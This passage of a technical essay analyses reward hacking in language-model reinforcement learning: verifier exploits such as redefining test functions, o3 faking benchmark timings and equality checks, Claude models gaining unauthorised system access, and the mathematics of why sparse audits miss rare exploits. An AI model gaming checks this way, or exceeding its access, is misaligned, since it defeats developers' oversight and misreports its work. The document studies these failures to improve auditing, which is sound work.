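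What the policy learns from correct answers also changes how often it produces exploits. The first term, *correctness-to-hack leakage*, measures whether exploits gain more from that learning than correct answers do. In the LeetCode environment, for example, a response that solves the problem and also defines its own `run_tests()` earns full reward. Rewarding it could make the policy more likely to define `run_tests()` in responses that do not solve the problem, which would be positive leakage. If learning to solve problems instead makes exploits rarer, the leakage is negative and can outweigh the bias.

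For a rare exploit, then, leakage largely decides the outcome. In the simplest case, the policy has one possible response of each kind and a separate parameter for each, and the equation reduces to

dz/dt = (1 − a)(p − g)

The exploit gains on the correct answer only if it is already the more common of the two. Suppose 30 per cent of responses are correct and 0.1 per cent are exploits. Both shares rise at first, but the proportional growth rate of correct answers is about three and a half times that of exploits. On a task so hard that only 0.01 per cent of responses are correct, the same exploit would have the higher growth rate. Moya and colleagues caution that this result depends on how the example is set up and need not hold for a neural network, in which the three kinds of response share parameters.

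Exploits can gain ground while correct answers also become more common, because the pass rate is rising. Correct answers become rarer only when

a · dq/dt > (1 − q) · da/dt

The left side is the correctness lost as exploits make up a larger share of the passes, and the right side is the correctness gained from a higher pass rate. Moya and colleagues simulated training on simple one-step tasks from three starting values of *q*. When exploits started at 10 per cent of the passes, correctness improved along with reward. At 50 per cent, correctness fell throughout. At 30 per cent, it improved at first and then fell, so early evidence of real progress would have been accurate but a poor guide to correctness at the end of the run.

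Moya and colleagues also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The weak check looked only at the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint that ended in the right two digits but was otherwise wrong, so the model could exploit the check by copying the hint. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the check accepted 99.4 per cent of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2 per cent of all responses were correct. Before GRPO, they had fine-tuned the model on examples of which 30 per cent were exploits, so this experiment shows a common exploit displacing correct answers, not a rare one emerging.

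### Why the training record cannot reveal exploits

A developer cannot, in general, recognise such a run from its logs. The proof compares two cases with the same prompts, weak check, starting policy, training algorithm and random choices. In the first case, every response that passes the weak check is correct, while in the second, some passing responses are wrong.

1. Both runs start from the same policy, so they draw the same prompt and sample the same response. The weak check gives it the same reward, because the reward depends on the response and not on whether the response is really correct. The optimiser therefore makes the same update, and the next step again starts from the same policy. By induction, the two records are identical at every step.
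2. A detector that uses only the record receives the same input in both cases and gives the same verdict.
3. The right verdict is "no exploits" in the first case and "exploits" in the second, so the detector is wrong in one of them.

Even if the detector makes random choices, it is equally likely to raise an alarm in both cases, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. The record in this proof can include every response, probability and gradient, so more detailed logging does not help.

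Moya and colleagues derive two further limits by similar reasoning. First, a developer who knows that the run contains exploits still cannot reliably identify them. For any passing response, some assignment of right and wrong answers fits the record and makes the developer's detector mislabel that response at least half the time. Second, no adjustment to training that relies on the record alone can be guaranteed to reduce exploits without reducing correct answers. Another assignment that fits the same record swaps exploits and correct answers, so an update that suppresses exploits under one assignment suppresses correct answers under the other. The second limit applies to penalties that keep the policy close to its starting point, since they use no information about correctness.

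The proofs assume that the weak check does not change during training and never rejects a correct answer. The limits still hold without the second assumption, because dropping it only adds possible cases. In practice, the most important assumption is that the weak check is the only source of knowledge about correctness. In the proofs, a guarantee must hold under every assignment of right and wrong answers, including absurd ones that a programmer would dismiss on reading the response. But reading may not be enough to detect a wrong answer that looks right, such as a program that fails on one unusual input, and only a stronger test can then distinguish it from a correct answer.

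### The unaudited run in the LeetCode environment

In Wong and colleagues' environment, an exploit grew from a very low rate without deliberate preparation of the model. Before training, Qwen3-4B replaced the test function, or tried to, in 0.09 per cent of its responses, about one in 1,100. In their first runs, of 200 steps each, the exploit took hold after about 80 to 100 steps, or 20,480 to 25,600 rollouts at 256 per step. After training, 79 per cent of responses to evaluation problems were exploits, and another 14 per cent solved the problem but also defined their own test function. In an unaudited run in the same environment, Li and colleagues found exploits in 24.2 per cent of training rollouts at step 80.

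At the starting rate, a step of 256 rollouts contains an average of 0.23 exploit attempts, or about one every four steps. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, the lowest exposure at which an exploit took hold was 1.92 rewards per step, more than eight times as high. The LeetCode exploit still spread, so 1.92 is not a general minimum. The two experiments used different models, tasks and learning rates, and the LeetCode exploit had another way to spread. Responses that both solved the problem and replaced the test function became more common alongside the exploits, and in some runs they later gave way to responses that only replaced the function. This is consistent with positive leakage, although Wong and colleagues did not measure it.

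A low starting rate does not always lead to this result. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the policy has to reach a target number with an arithmetic expression, and it can pass the weak check by changing the target. Only two of eight ordinary models learned to do this during reinforcement learning. The researchers then took models that had not learned the exploit and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 examples, 1.2 per cent of which contained it. All of these models still started reinforcement learning with an exploit rate near zero, but most learned the exploit within 100 steps, and two peaked at 80 to 90 per cent. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero. Two models with almost the same measured exploit rate can therefore behave very differently once training begins.

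### Padding that the reward does not count

In most environments, researchers can only estimate the true value of each rollout. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built an environment where a program calculates it exactly. The task is to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a software agent's action. Each situation has ten features, such as the tool, the target domain and the user's role, giving 124,416 possible situations. Because the program can check all of them, it can find every smallest set of features that is enough to settle a decision.

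The true reward for an explanation is high if the features it cites matter and cover one of these smallest sets. One of the weak checks tests only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision. An explanation can pass it by citing almost every feature, because the check doesn't penalize extra features.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model against this weak check for 150 steps and tested it on 96 situations with rules it had not seen. The final explanations averaged 0.940 on the weak check, but their true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. A second run with a different random seed ended lower, at 0.639, while two control runs trained on the true reward reached 0.838 and 0.905. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 during training, and one late explanation cited eight features when three were enough to settle the decision. The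 explanations did not get longer, so a length limit would not have caught the change.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. In ten further runs with different software, the model trained on the weak check ended below its control every time, and by more than two standard errors in seven runs. The gap ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. None of the causes Arunkumar and colleagues tested accounted for the difference. The starting model already cited about six features per explanation, so training amplified a tendency that any audit could have detected from the start.

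### A stronger check on every rollout

If the weak check is the problem, developers can replace it with a better one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this on open-ended medical and scientific questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Each question comes with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and a language model judges which criteria an answer meets. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the larger GPT-OSS-120B. The smaller judge agreed with a reference panel on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of scientific ones, while the larger judge agreed on 92 per cent of both.

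The reference panel consisted of three leading models from different companies and was not used in training. Every 25 training iterations, Mahmoud and colleagues counted the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit but which all three models rejected.

| Judge used in training | Wrong share of new credits, medical | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
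| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The policy trained with the smaller judge increasingly learned to exploit the judge's errors. Training with the larger judge produced about a seventh as many wrongly awarded credits. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the smaller judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the larger judge was still improving at the end of training.

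With the larger judge, between 15 and 28 per cent of new credits were still wrong. The errors were of the same kinds, most often credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. The larger judge also could not correct for what the rubrics left out. When strong judges compared answers without a rubric, they preferred those of the untrained model, because training had made answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. The count of wrong credits depends on the judgment of the panel, which is made of language models, but it is conservative because all three members had to reject a criterion.

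### Random errors and systematic errors

Other experiments suggest that an imperfect check matters less than this implies. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and deliberately corrupted the rewards. Each group of test results had a fixed probability of being inverted, which swapped all its passes and failures. The model's average score on 90 other problems was 0.890 without errors. It stayed within one percentage point of that score with up to 20 per cent of groups inverted, was 2.0 points lower at 30 per cent, and fell substantially from 40 per cent. The measurements are uncertain, and the true loss at 20 per cent could be as large as 2.9 points.

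The reason lies in the advantages. Inverting a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability ν, the average advantage is

(1 − ν)A + ν(−A) = (1 − 2ν)A

At ν = 0.2, the average push is 60 per cent of its normal size and still points in the right direction. The errors do not depend on what the response contains, so they slow learning without earning any style of answer more reward.

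An exploit is a checking error that depends on the response. The weak check makes this error every time the same trick appears, and the policy can produce the trick more often. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments do not model such persistent blind spots. When they used language models as judges, whose errors are not random, the results varied more. The best score during training was 0.871 with a large judge, 0.704 with a small one, and 0.900 with the real tests.

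*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error directly by training two models on sums of decimal numbers and deliberately adding errors to a correct check. Random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. Consistently rejecting correct answers in a certain format had a similar effect, because the model learned to avoid that format. Consistently accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. When the check accepted answers that were close to correct, it was accepting almost every wrong answer the model gave by about step 50 (12,800 rollouts), and the model stopped improving.

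The damage depended on which behaviour the faulty check rewarded. In one run, the check passed any response containing "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word and continued to reason mostly correctly, so its accuracy levelled off below the normal result. In another run, the check passed any response containing "python". The model learned to write Python code and invent its output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The error rate at the start of training was a poor guide to the damage. A check that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to a worse model.

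Random errors can also do harm. In the access-rule experiment, Arunkumar and colleagues gave each of the ten features a 15 per cent chance of being misread, which affected about 80 per cent of explanations. The trained models ended at 0.678 and 0.648, below their starting point of 0.731. A tolerance of 20 per cent for whole groups of verdicts is therefore a poor guide to the effect of other kinds of error, and developers cannot infer from either number how much error they can tolerate when the policy can choose to trigger it.

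### Whether successful exploits reveal themselves

The main objection to worrying about missed exploits is that an exploit has to become common to do much harm, and random audits find common things easily. This is largely right in the LeetCode environment, where exploits appear in 24.2 per cent of rollouts and 11 random audits have a 95 per cent chance of including one. If 700 audits are spread over a run of 102,400 rollouts, 11 audits cover about 1,600 rollouts, or six training steps. The objection is even stronger for the rubric experiment with the smaller judge, where 39 per cent of new medical credits were wrong at the first measurement. A reviewer with a reliable reference would have needed to check only a handful of those credits to find an error.

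However, the objection depends on the audited fraction and on whether auditors recognise an exploit when they read one. If auditors read one rollout in 10,000, the 11 audits would take 110,000 rollouts, more than the whole LeetCode run. When Arunkumar and colleagues took the model that had learned padding and tested it on real access rules, it had the highest overall score of the models they compared. It cited nearly every relevant feature, and the score gave too little weight to the irrelevant ones, so an auditor who relied on that score would have seen an improvement.

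An exploit that works in only a few environments cannot become common across the whole run, even if the policy always uses it in those environments. Many such exploits together might show up in audits and still be hard to remove. Suppose 100 of 10,000 environments each have a different loophole, the policy uses it every time, and every environment supplies the same number of rollouts. One rollout in 100 is then an exploit, and auditing 1,000 random rollouts finds about ten. If developers repair the environments where those ten occurred, about 90 loopholes remain.

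Catching an exploit late also leaves the effects of earlier rewards in the policy. On average, auditors catch the first exploit only after training has rewarded 1/*f* exploits. A developer who has saved earlier versions of the policy can go back to one from before the exploit took hold, but must then repeat the training since that version. Adding some correct feedback may not be enough. In the "python" experiment, Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty check with the correct one at every tenth step, which amounts to a strong check on 10 per cent of all rollouts. This only slightly delayed the collapse in the model's accuracy. Using the correct check at every second step prevented the collapse.

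Blocking one exploit may not end the problem. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues told the judge in advance to reject one of the model's worthless answers, and in all four a different worthless answer spread.

Some exploits fade instead of spreading. Egashira and colleagues rewarded different three-word phrases and measured whether responses containing each phrase tended to be better or worse than average according to the correct check. Rare phrases that went with worse answers became rarer during training and did no damage, because learning to answer correctly reduced their use. Random audits would probably miss such an exploit, but missing it would do little harm. However, the phrases were chosen from those in 5 to 15 per cent of the starting model's responses, so even the rare ones were far more common than one in ten thousand.

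An exploit can also become common and then give way to another. Lyu and colleagues prepared two runs in which the starting model answered with a lone "{" at least 3.6 times as often as with "Thought process:". The judge accepted "{" on 69 per cent of problems and "Thought process:" on 86 per cent. The "{" spread first because the model produced it more often. Once it filled most groups, its advantage shrank, and "Thought process:" gained on it because the judge accepted that answer more often, replacing it by step 300. Auditors who looked only at the end of such a run would find the second exploit, and a developer who repaired the judge based on that finding would leave the first one open.

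## How training compute changes the gap

The number of rollouts in a run depends on how much compute developers use and how they allocate it. If the number of reviewers stays the same, the audited fraction falls as the number of rollouts grows, and published runs give some idea of how fast.

### Rollouts in one published run

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how a model's results improve with longer training. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one of the processors that train these models. In their usual setting, each training step samples 16 responses, or rollouts, to each of 48 mathematics problems, for a total of 768. A thousand steps take about 1,500 GPU-hours, so one GPU-hour produces about 512 rollouts.

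Their largest run on a model with 8 billion parameters lasted 7,400 steps, used 100,000 GPU-hours and had a batch size of 2,048. If the batch size counts rollouts, the run produced

7,400 × 2,048 ≈ 15.2 million rollouts

One passage in the paper gives the batch as 2,048 prompts rather than 2,048 rollouts, which at 16 responses per prompt would make 242 million rollouts in total. The lower number is more plausible. Khatri and colleagues describe their larger batches as 2.5 times the usual size, which roughly fits 2,048 rollouts against 768. The higher number would also mean that each GPU-hour produced nearly five times as many rollouts as in the smaller runs.

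With 700 random audits, *f* would be one in 21,650, compared with one in 146 for the LeetCode run. The lowest number of exploits that Lyu and colleagues recorded before an exploit took hold was 234. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching one of the first 234, auditors would have to read about 194,000 rollouts. At ten minutes each, that is about 16 years of full-time work for one person.

Compute can also go towards audits if a program can perform them. Each rollout in this run took about 24 seconds of one GPU's time, including its share of the training. Applying a strong check that used ten times as much compute as a rollout to 1.3 per cent of rollouts would provide the same 194,000 audits and add 13 per cent to the run's compute. More compute therefore widens the gap mainly when a reliable verdict needs a person.

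The 15.2 million rollouts came from only about 52,000 problems, an average of roughly 290 per problem. Longer training meant more passes over the same problems, with no new ones to inspect. The rollouts were not spread evenly, because the training software permanently dropped a problem once the policy passed it 90 per cent of the time. Later rollouts therefore went to harder problems, where a rewarded exploit has a larger advantage.

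The same rule would limit an exploit that works on a single problem. Once the exploit raised the problem's pass rate to 90 per cent, the rule would remove the problem from the run. Auditors who sampled only later rollouts would not see the exploit, although the policy might have learned a habit from it.

Khatri and colleagues also cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar increase from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. Some of the added compute may have gone into larger models or longer responses.

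### More attempts at each problem

The number of rollouts in a run is the product of three quantities that developers can set separately:

N = problems per step × rollouts per problem × steps

In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for the combination that gives the best model for a given *N*. Their experiments used three models and about 120,000 GPU-hours. With 32 problems per step, small groups of rollouts improved the model quickly but then stopped helping, and larger groups overtook them as the budget grew. The best number of rollouts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off.

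The best group size levelled off at a point that depended on the problems. On an easy set, which the starting model solved 30 to 60 per cent of the time, it rose to 512, and Cheng and colleagues found no further gain from groups of up to 2,048. On a hard set, which the model solved at most 6.25 per cent of the time, it levelled off earlier, and groups of 512 led to a worse final model. With 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the best group size was 256, and larger groups led to overfitting. Cheng and colleagues expected a limit because a fixed model can learn only so much from a fixed set of problems.

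Cheng and colleagues attribute the benefit of larger groups to broader exploration. Larger groups also give a more accurate average reward, but that does not seem to explain the benefit. In one experiment, they sampled 256 responses to each problem, calculated the advantages from all of them, and updated the policy on a random 64. The resulting model was about as good as one trained with groups of 64, and worse than one that learned from all 256. Larger groups also increased the share of hard problems that the model answered correctly at least once.

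Large groups should find rare exploits for the same reason. If one response in 1,000 to a given problem contains an exploit, a group of 8 responses has a 0.8 per cent chance of including one, and a group of 512 has a 40 per cent chance. If auditors keep reading one rollout from every group as the group size grows from 8 to 512, the share of rollouts they check falls from one in 8 to one in 512.

Developers can also enlarge a step by adding problems. The Tencent paper *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested batches of 512 to 32,768 responses, raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. At batch sizes up to 8,192, models learned about equally well from the same total number of responses. Larger batches produced responses up to 2.29 times faster on the same hardware. Reviewers who read the same number of responses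 each day would then read a smaller share of them before the run ends.

If larger batches diluted the effect of each rewarded exploit, developers could enlarge them without adding audits. Within the range where the Tencent team found equal learning, there is probably little dilution, because a response seems to teach the policy about as much in a large batch as in a small one. Without the higher learning rate, doubling the batch raised the number of responses needed by 67 per cent, which suggests some dilution. The team measured progress on mathematics and did not track exploits.

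### Ten times the rollouts

Suppose a developer increases training from ten million rollouts, with 1,000 audits, to 100 million rollouts. The table uses the 1/*f* lag and the rule of three from the earlier calculations.

| Rollouts | Audits | Audited fraction *f* | Average number of exploits up to the first catch | Most exploits the run could plausibly contain if audits find none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
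| 10 million | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 100 million | 1,000 (fixed) | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 100 million | 2,000 (doubled) | 1 in 50,000 | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| 100 million | 10,000 (tenfold) | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |

If a developer runs ten times as many rollouts and doubles the audits, the lag is half what it would be with fixed audits, but still five times what it was before the run grew. If the developer does this for three generations of models, rollouts grow a thousandfold and audits eightfold, so the lag grows by a factor of 125, to 1.25 million exploits.

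### Longer tasks

Extra compute does not always go toward more attempts, because developers may spend it on longer responses to achieve a higher pass rate. Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on response length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000. According to their fitted curves, this increased the best achievable pass rate from 0.610 to 0.645, but the model needed 4.4 times as much compute to make half of its possible progress.

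For software agents, the change can be much larger. If every response in the 15.2-million-rollout run had reached 14,000 tokens, the total would have been about 212 billion tokens. That would cover only about 16,300 runs of the same length as the 13-million-token attempt at a research paper that Pilditch and colleagues examined. With 700 audits, auditors would read one run in 23 and first catch an exploit after it had earned 23 rewards on average.

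However, each transcript would be about 930 times as long. If reading time grew in proportion, the hours needed to read 700 short responses would cover only three-quarters of one transcript, and *f* would be one in 21,650 again. *f* would be lower if reviewers spent extra time connecting events far apart in the record, and higher if they could judge the outcome without reading every step. Long tasks do make very rare exploits less likely to appear, since an exploit with a rate of one in a million would probably not occur in 16,300 attempts.

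### Exploits found by reasoning

The calculations so far treat each rollout as a random draw. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that this describes older systems better than recent ones. Older systems tended to find exploits by trying things at random, and the exploits were either simple or slow to learn. Recent models often reason about how a task is scored and then plan an exploit.

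METR, which tests the capabilities of AI systems, describes examples from OpenAI's o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor, and the scorer compared the program's output with a precomputed answer. The code o3 wrote searched the running program for that answer, returned it, and disabled the synchronisation that the timer relied on, so the work seemed to take almost no time. In another case, o3 redefined the equality test so that any comparison with the right answer succeeded. A random search would be unlikely to produce either exploit. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the first exploit followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time.

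METR found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks it eventually occurred in every run. METR suggests the rate was higher on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have prompted the idea, but notes that the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder. The model earned no reward in these tests, so the percentages are evidence of habits it had learned in training, and the exploit rate during training may have been different.

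Better search raises the exploit rate *p* equally in audited and unaudited rollouts. The range of rates that fall between the two budgets depends only on *N*/*m*, so better search does not widen it. At a rate of 0.7 per cent, about 430 random audits would be enough to include an exploit, and on the task where o3 always cheated, one would be enough. Reasoning does change which exploits fall within the range. An exploit that requires several correct steps may be practically impossible for a random search to find, yet occur once in a million rollouts when the policy can plan.

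A policy that has learned to inspect the scorer can also find a different exploit for each environment, so developers must fix them one by one. Such exploits may also be harder to recognise. METR writes that some cases are obvious because the model describes its strategy, while others require knowing the task and reading the code carefully. The essay on deliberate reward hacking describes a Sakana AI system meant to speed up programs. One of the system's programs reused memory in which the reference program had left the answer. Sakana missed the exploit, and outside researchers found it after the company released the system.

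Accounts of newer models are consistent with this pattern but give little evidence of its size. Anthropic writes in its risk report on Mythos Preview that the model's skill in software engineering and cybersecurity makes it better at working around restrictions. Fortune (2026) reports that Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in after its agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face, attributed the agents' behaviour to score-seeking and not to a longer-term scheme. Greater capability also has an opposite effect, because exploits have a smaller advantage over a policy that solves more tasks honestly. Neither account shows which effect is stronger.

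### More tools to check

Giving an agent more tools creates more ways for it to go wrong, even if the number of rollouts stays the same. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that the share of those ways that evaluation covers falls towards zero unless the evaluation budget grows with the square of the number of tools.

They describe the quality of an agent's work as a list of separate dimensions, such as whether it uses a given tool correctly. Each tool adds at least one dimension, and so does each pair of tools that interact. For example, an agent may search a database correctly and write a file correctly, but put the wrong search result in the file. With *T* tools, the number of dimensions is at least

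Q(T) = T + α · T(T − 1)/2

where α is the fraction of pairs that interact. If developers spend E(T) on evaluation and each dimension takes at least *c* to check, they can check at most E(T)/c dimensions. The share they cover is then at most

E(T)/(c · Q(T)) ≤ 2E(T) / (α · c · T(T − 1))

The denominator on the right grows with the square of *T*, so coverage tends to zero if the checking budget grows more slowly than that. Suppose half of all pairs of tools interact and developers can run three checks per tool. They could cover 92 per cent of the dimensions with 10 tools, 52 per cent with 20, and 12 per cent with 100.

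Auditors have a sensitivity of zero to an exploit on an unchecked dimension. The mathematics of coverage is sound, but it relies on assumptions that may not hold:

- *A constant fraction of pairs interacts.* Wang and Huang rule out α = 0 because combining tools would then be pointless. However, α could shrink as tools multiply. If each tool interacts with at most ten others, there are at most five interacting pairs per tool, and spending that grows in proportion to *T* is enough to check them all.
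- *Each dimension needs its own check.* A test of the final result can catch errors in many interactions at once. Wang and Huang reply that a single score carries only one dimension of feedback. But the agent in their own model also maximises a single number, to which every checked dimension contributes. A test that fails whenever any step goes wrong gives the agent a reason to get every step right.
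- *All dimensions count equally.* If an agent rarely combines certain tools, leaving that combination unchecked costs little in ordinary use. This is less reassuring for rare exploits, since one unchecked combination may be all that an exploit needs.
- *The number of tools is well defined.* A command line could count as one tool or as thousands.

Wang and Huang also conclude that reward hacking worsens without limit as coverage falls, but this does not follow from their proof. In their model, an agent values every dimension because it shares the designers' aims, and it also values checked dimensions for the score, so it puts too little effort into unchecked ones. But if nothing is checked, no dimension gets extra effort because of the score, and the agent divides its effort exactly as the designers want.

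In a simple case, every dimension is equally important, quality grows with the square root of effort, and the score and the shared aims each have half the influence on checked dimensions. The loss compared with ideal work is then 1.2 per cent when evaluation covers 90 per cent of the dimensions, 5.7 per cent when it covers a third, and 0.5 per cent when it covers 1 per cent. The loss keeps growing as coverage shrinks only if the score also gives more weight to each remaining check or the agent comes to care more about the score. Both could happen in training, but the proof doesn't assume either.

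The argument is a reason to add checks along with tools, especially for the combinations of tools that agents use. We cannot use it to predict how much worse a particular agent will behave. Wang and Huang suggest giving the same model different numbers of tools and measuring the quality of work that nobody scores, but they leave the experiment to future research.

### Exploring less

Developers can also audit a larger fraction of rollouts by running fewer of them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August, reports that the company had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for its unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Most training had resumed by the time of the post, but some high-risk environments were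 to stay paused until staff could review them by hand. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that OpenAI had also paused some work on its models over safety concerns.

Anthropic had slowed its training for similar reasons earlier in the year. In February, it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began to address notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. In April, it paused changes to its training environments for about a month. During the pause, it flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and returned those to training only after repairs.

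While an environment is paused, it produces no new rollouts, so reviewers can catch up. But Anthropic paused environments after it had already seen worrying behaviour. The pauses are evidence that a large developer can reduce exploration, but they do not show what ratio of audits to rollouts would have prevented the problem.

The cost of exploring less depends on when in the run a developer does it. Khatri and colleagues describe progress with a curve that rises and then flattens. The share of the achievable improvement that a run has reached after *C* GPU-hours is

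1 / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible progress and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For the batch size in their largest run, C_mid was 10,909 and B was 1.70. The model had therefore made about 93 per cent of its possible progress after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98 per cent after 100,000. Stopping halfway would have avoided about 7.6 million rollouts, doubled *f* for the same number of audits, and given up about 5 per cent of the possible improvement. A developer competing for the best model may still want that 5 per cent.

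A limit based on audits alone would be much stricter. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching an exploit within its first *R* rewards, a developer with *m* audits can run at most *mR*/3 rollouts. With 700 audits and the values of *R* from Lyu and colleagues (234 to 804), the limit is about 55,000 to 188,000 rollouts. The largest run by Khatri and colleagues would have reached it after 27 to 92 of its 7,400 steps.

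## How much feedback a given amount of optimisation needs

When the weak check is a reward model, developers use part of their checking budget before training starts. The reward model learns from *labels*, each recording which of two responses a person preferred. The number of labels developers need depends on how hard they then optimise the policy against the reward model.

### Measuring optimisation

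Researchers usually measure optimisation by the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) of the new policy π from the starting policy π₀. For a prompt *x*, it is

KL = Σ π(y | x) · ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where the sum runs over all possible responses *y*. The result is zero if the policy has not changed. If the new policy always gives a response that used to have a probability of one in 1,000, the KL divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9.

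The simplest way to optimise against a reward model involves no training. *Best-of-n sampling* draws *n* responses to a prompt from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To derive this, let *u* be the share of the starting policy's responses that score lower than a given response. For a single random response, *u* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. For the best of *n* responses, *u* has probability density n·u^(n−1). Selection therefore multiplies the probability of a response with rank *u* by that factor. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor over selected responses, which is ln n − (n − 1)/n. It is 5.9 for best-of-1,000 sampling, and each further tenfold increase in *n* adds about 2.3.

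Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can optimise against a reward model before it misleads them. Because enough human labels would have cost too much, a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller *proxy* models learned from 90,000 of them. The researchers then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. Writing d for √KL, they found that the gold reward R followed

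R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. In the first formula, the gold reward initially grows in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. It peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, even though the proxy's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

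More labels raised the gold reward and reduced its decline, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, but training a proxy four times on the same labels did not.

### A law that includes the number of labels

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose the missing formula. They start from a simplified model of the problem:

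- There is a large collection of possible responses, and the gold reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
- Each response suits a given prompt with probability *c*. A higher *c* means that labels collected for one prompt are more useful for others.
- Someone compares *M* pairs of responses, chosen without knowing the rewards or the prompts to come.
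- The starting policy picks a suitable response without knowing its reward, so it earns μ on average. The optimised policy can use the labels, but its KL divergence from the starting policy may not exceed a budget *K* (which is no longer the size of a group, as it was for GRPO).

The gain Δ is the optimised policy's average reward minus μ. Two separate arguments limit it.

1. *The KL budget.* Under the starting policy, the reward of the chosen response follows a normal distribution. Raising the mean of that distribution by Δ requires a KL divergence of at least Δ²/(2σ²), so Δ can be at most σ√(2K).
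2. *The labels.* *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses, and the labels give no information about any others. The policy can do no better than choose the best labelled response that suits the prompt. On average, at most 2*cM* labelled responses do. The highest of *k* independent normal draws is, on average, at most σ√(2 ln k) above the mean, which leads to a limit of σ√(2 ln(1 + 2cM)).

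Together, the two limits give

Δ ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2cM) } )

Apart from constants, the gain grows at most like √(min(ln M, K)).

Aouad and colleagues also describe a procedure that comes close to this limit. It takes about √(2M) responses, ranks them by comparing every pair once, and picks the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt. The gain has the same form, with ln(c√(2M)) in place of ln(1 + 2cM). For large *M*, the two results differ by a factor of about √2. If the labels contain random errors, the procedure ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win, and the law keeps the same form.

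Aouad and colleagues therefore advise setting *K* near ln(cM). A smaller budget does not make full use of the labels, and they warn that a larger one may lead the policy to over-optimise. In their model, however, a larger budget is useless but not harmful. The proxy in their proofs gives each response its expected reward given the labels, so its scores are right on average and more optimisation never lowers the expected gold reward. The model accounts for the levelling off that Gao and colleagues saw, but a decline in gold reward requires a proxy with systematic errors.

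### Labels for a larger search

We can combine this law with the KL formula for best-of-n sampling to estimate how many labels a search needs. (The combination is an original calculation.) For large *n*, the KL divergence is close to ln n − 1, so e^K is about 0.37*n*. In the upper limit, the labels stop restricting the gain when 1 + 2*cM* reaches e^K:

M ≈ 0.18 · n/c

This is the fewest labels that could be enough. In the formula for the pairwise procedure, the labels stop restricting the gain when c√(2M) reaches e^K:

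M ≈ 0.068 · n²/c²

The labels needed therefore grow at least in proportion to *n*, and at most in proportion to *n*². If every response suits every prompt (*c* = 1), the numbers are:

| Responses per prompt (*n*) | KL divergence | Fewest labels that could be enough | Labels for the pairwise procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 18 | 690 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 184 | 67,800 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 1,839 | 6.8 million |

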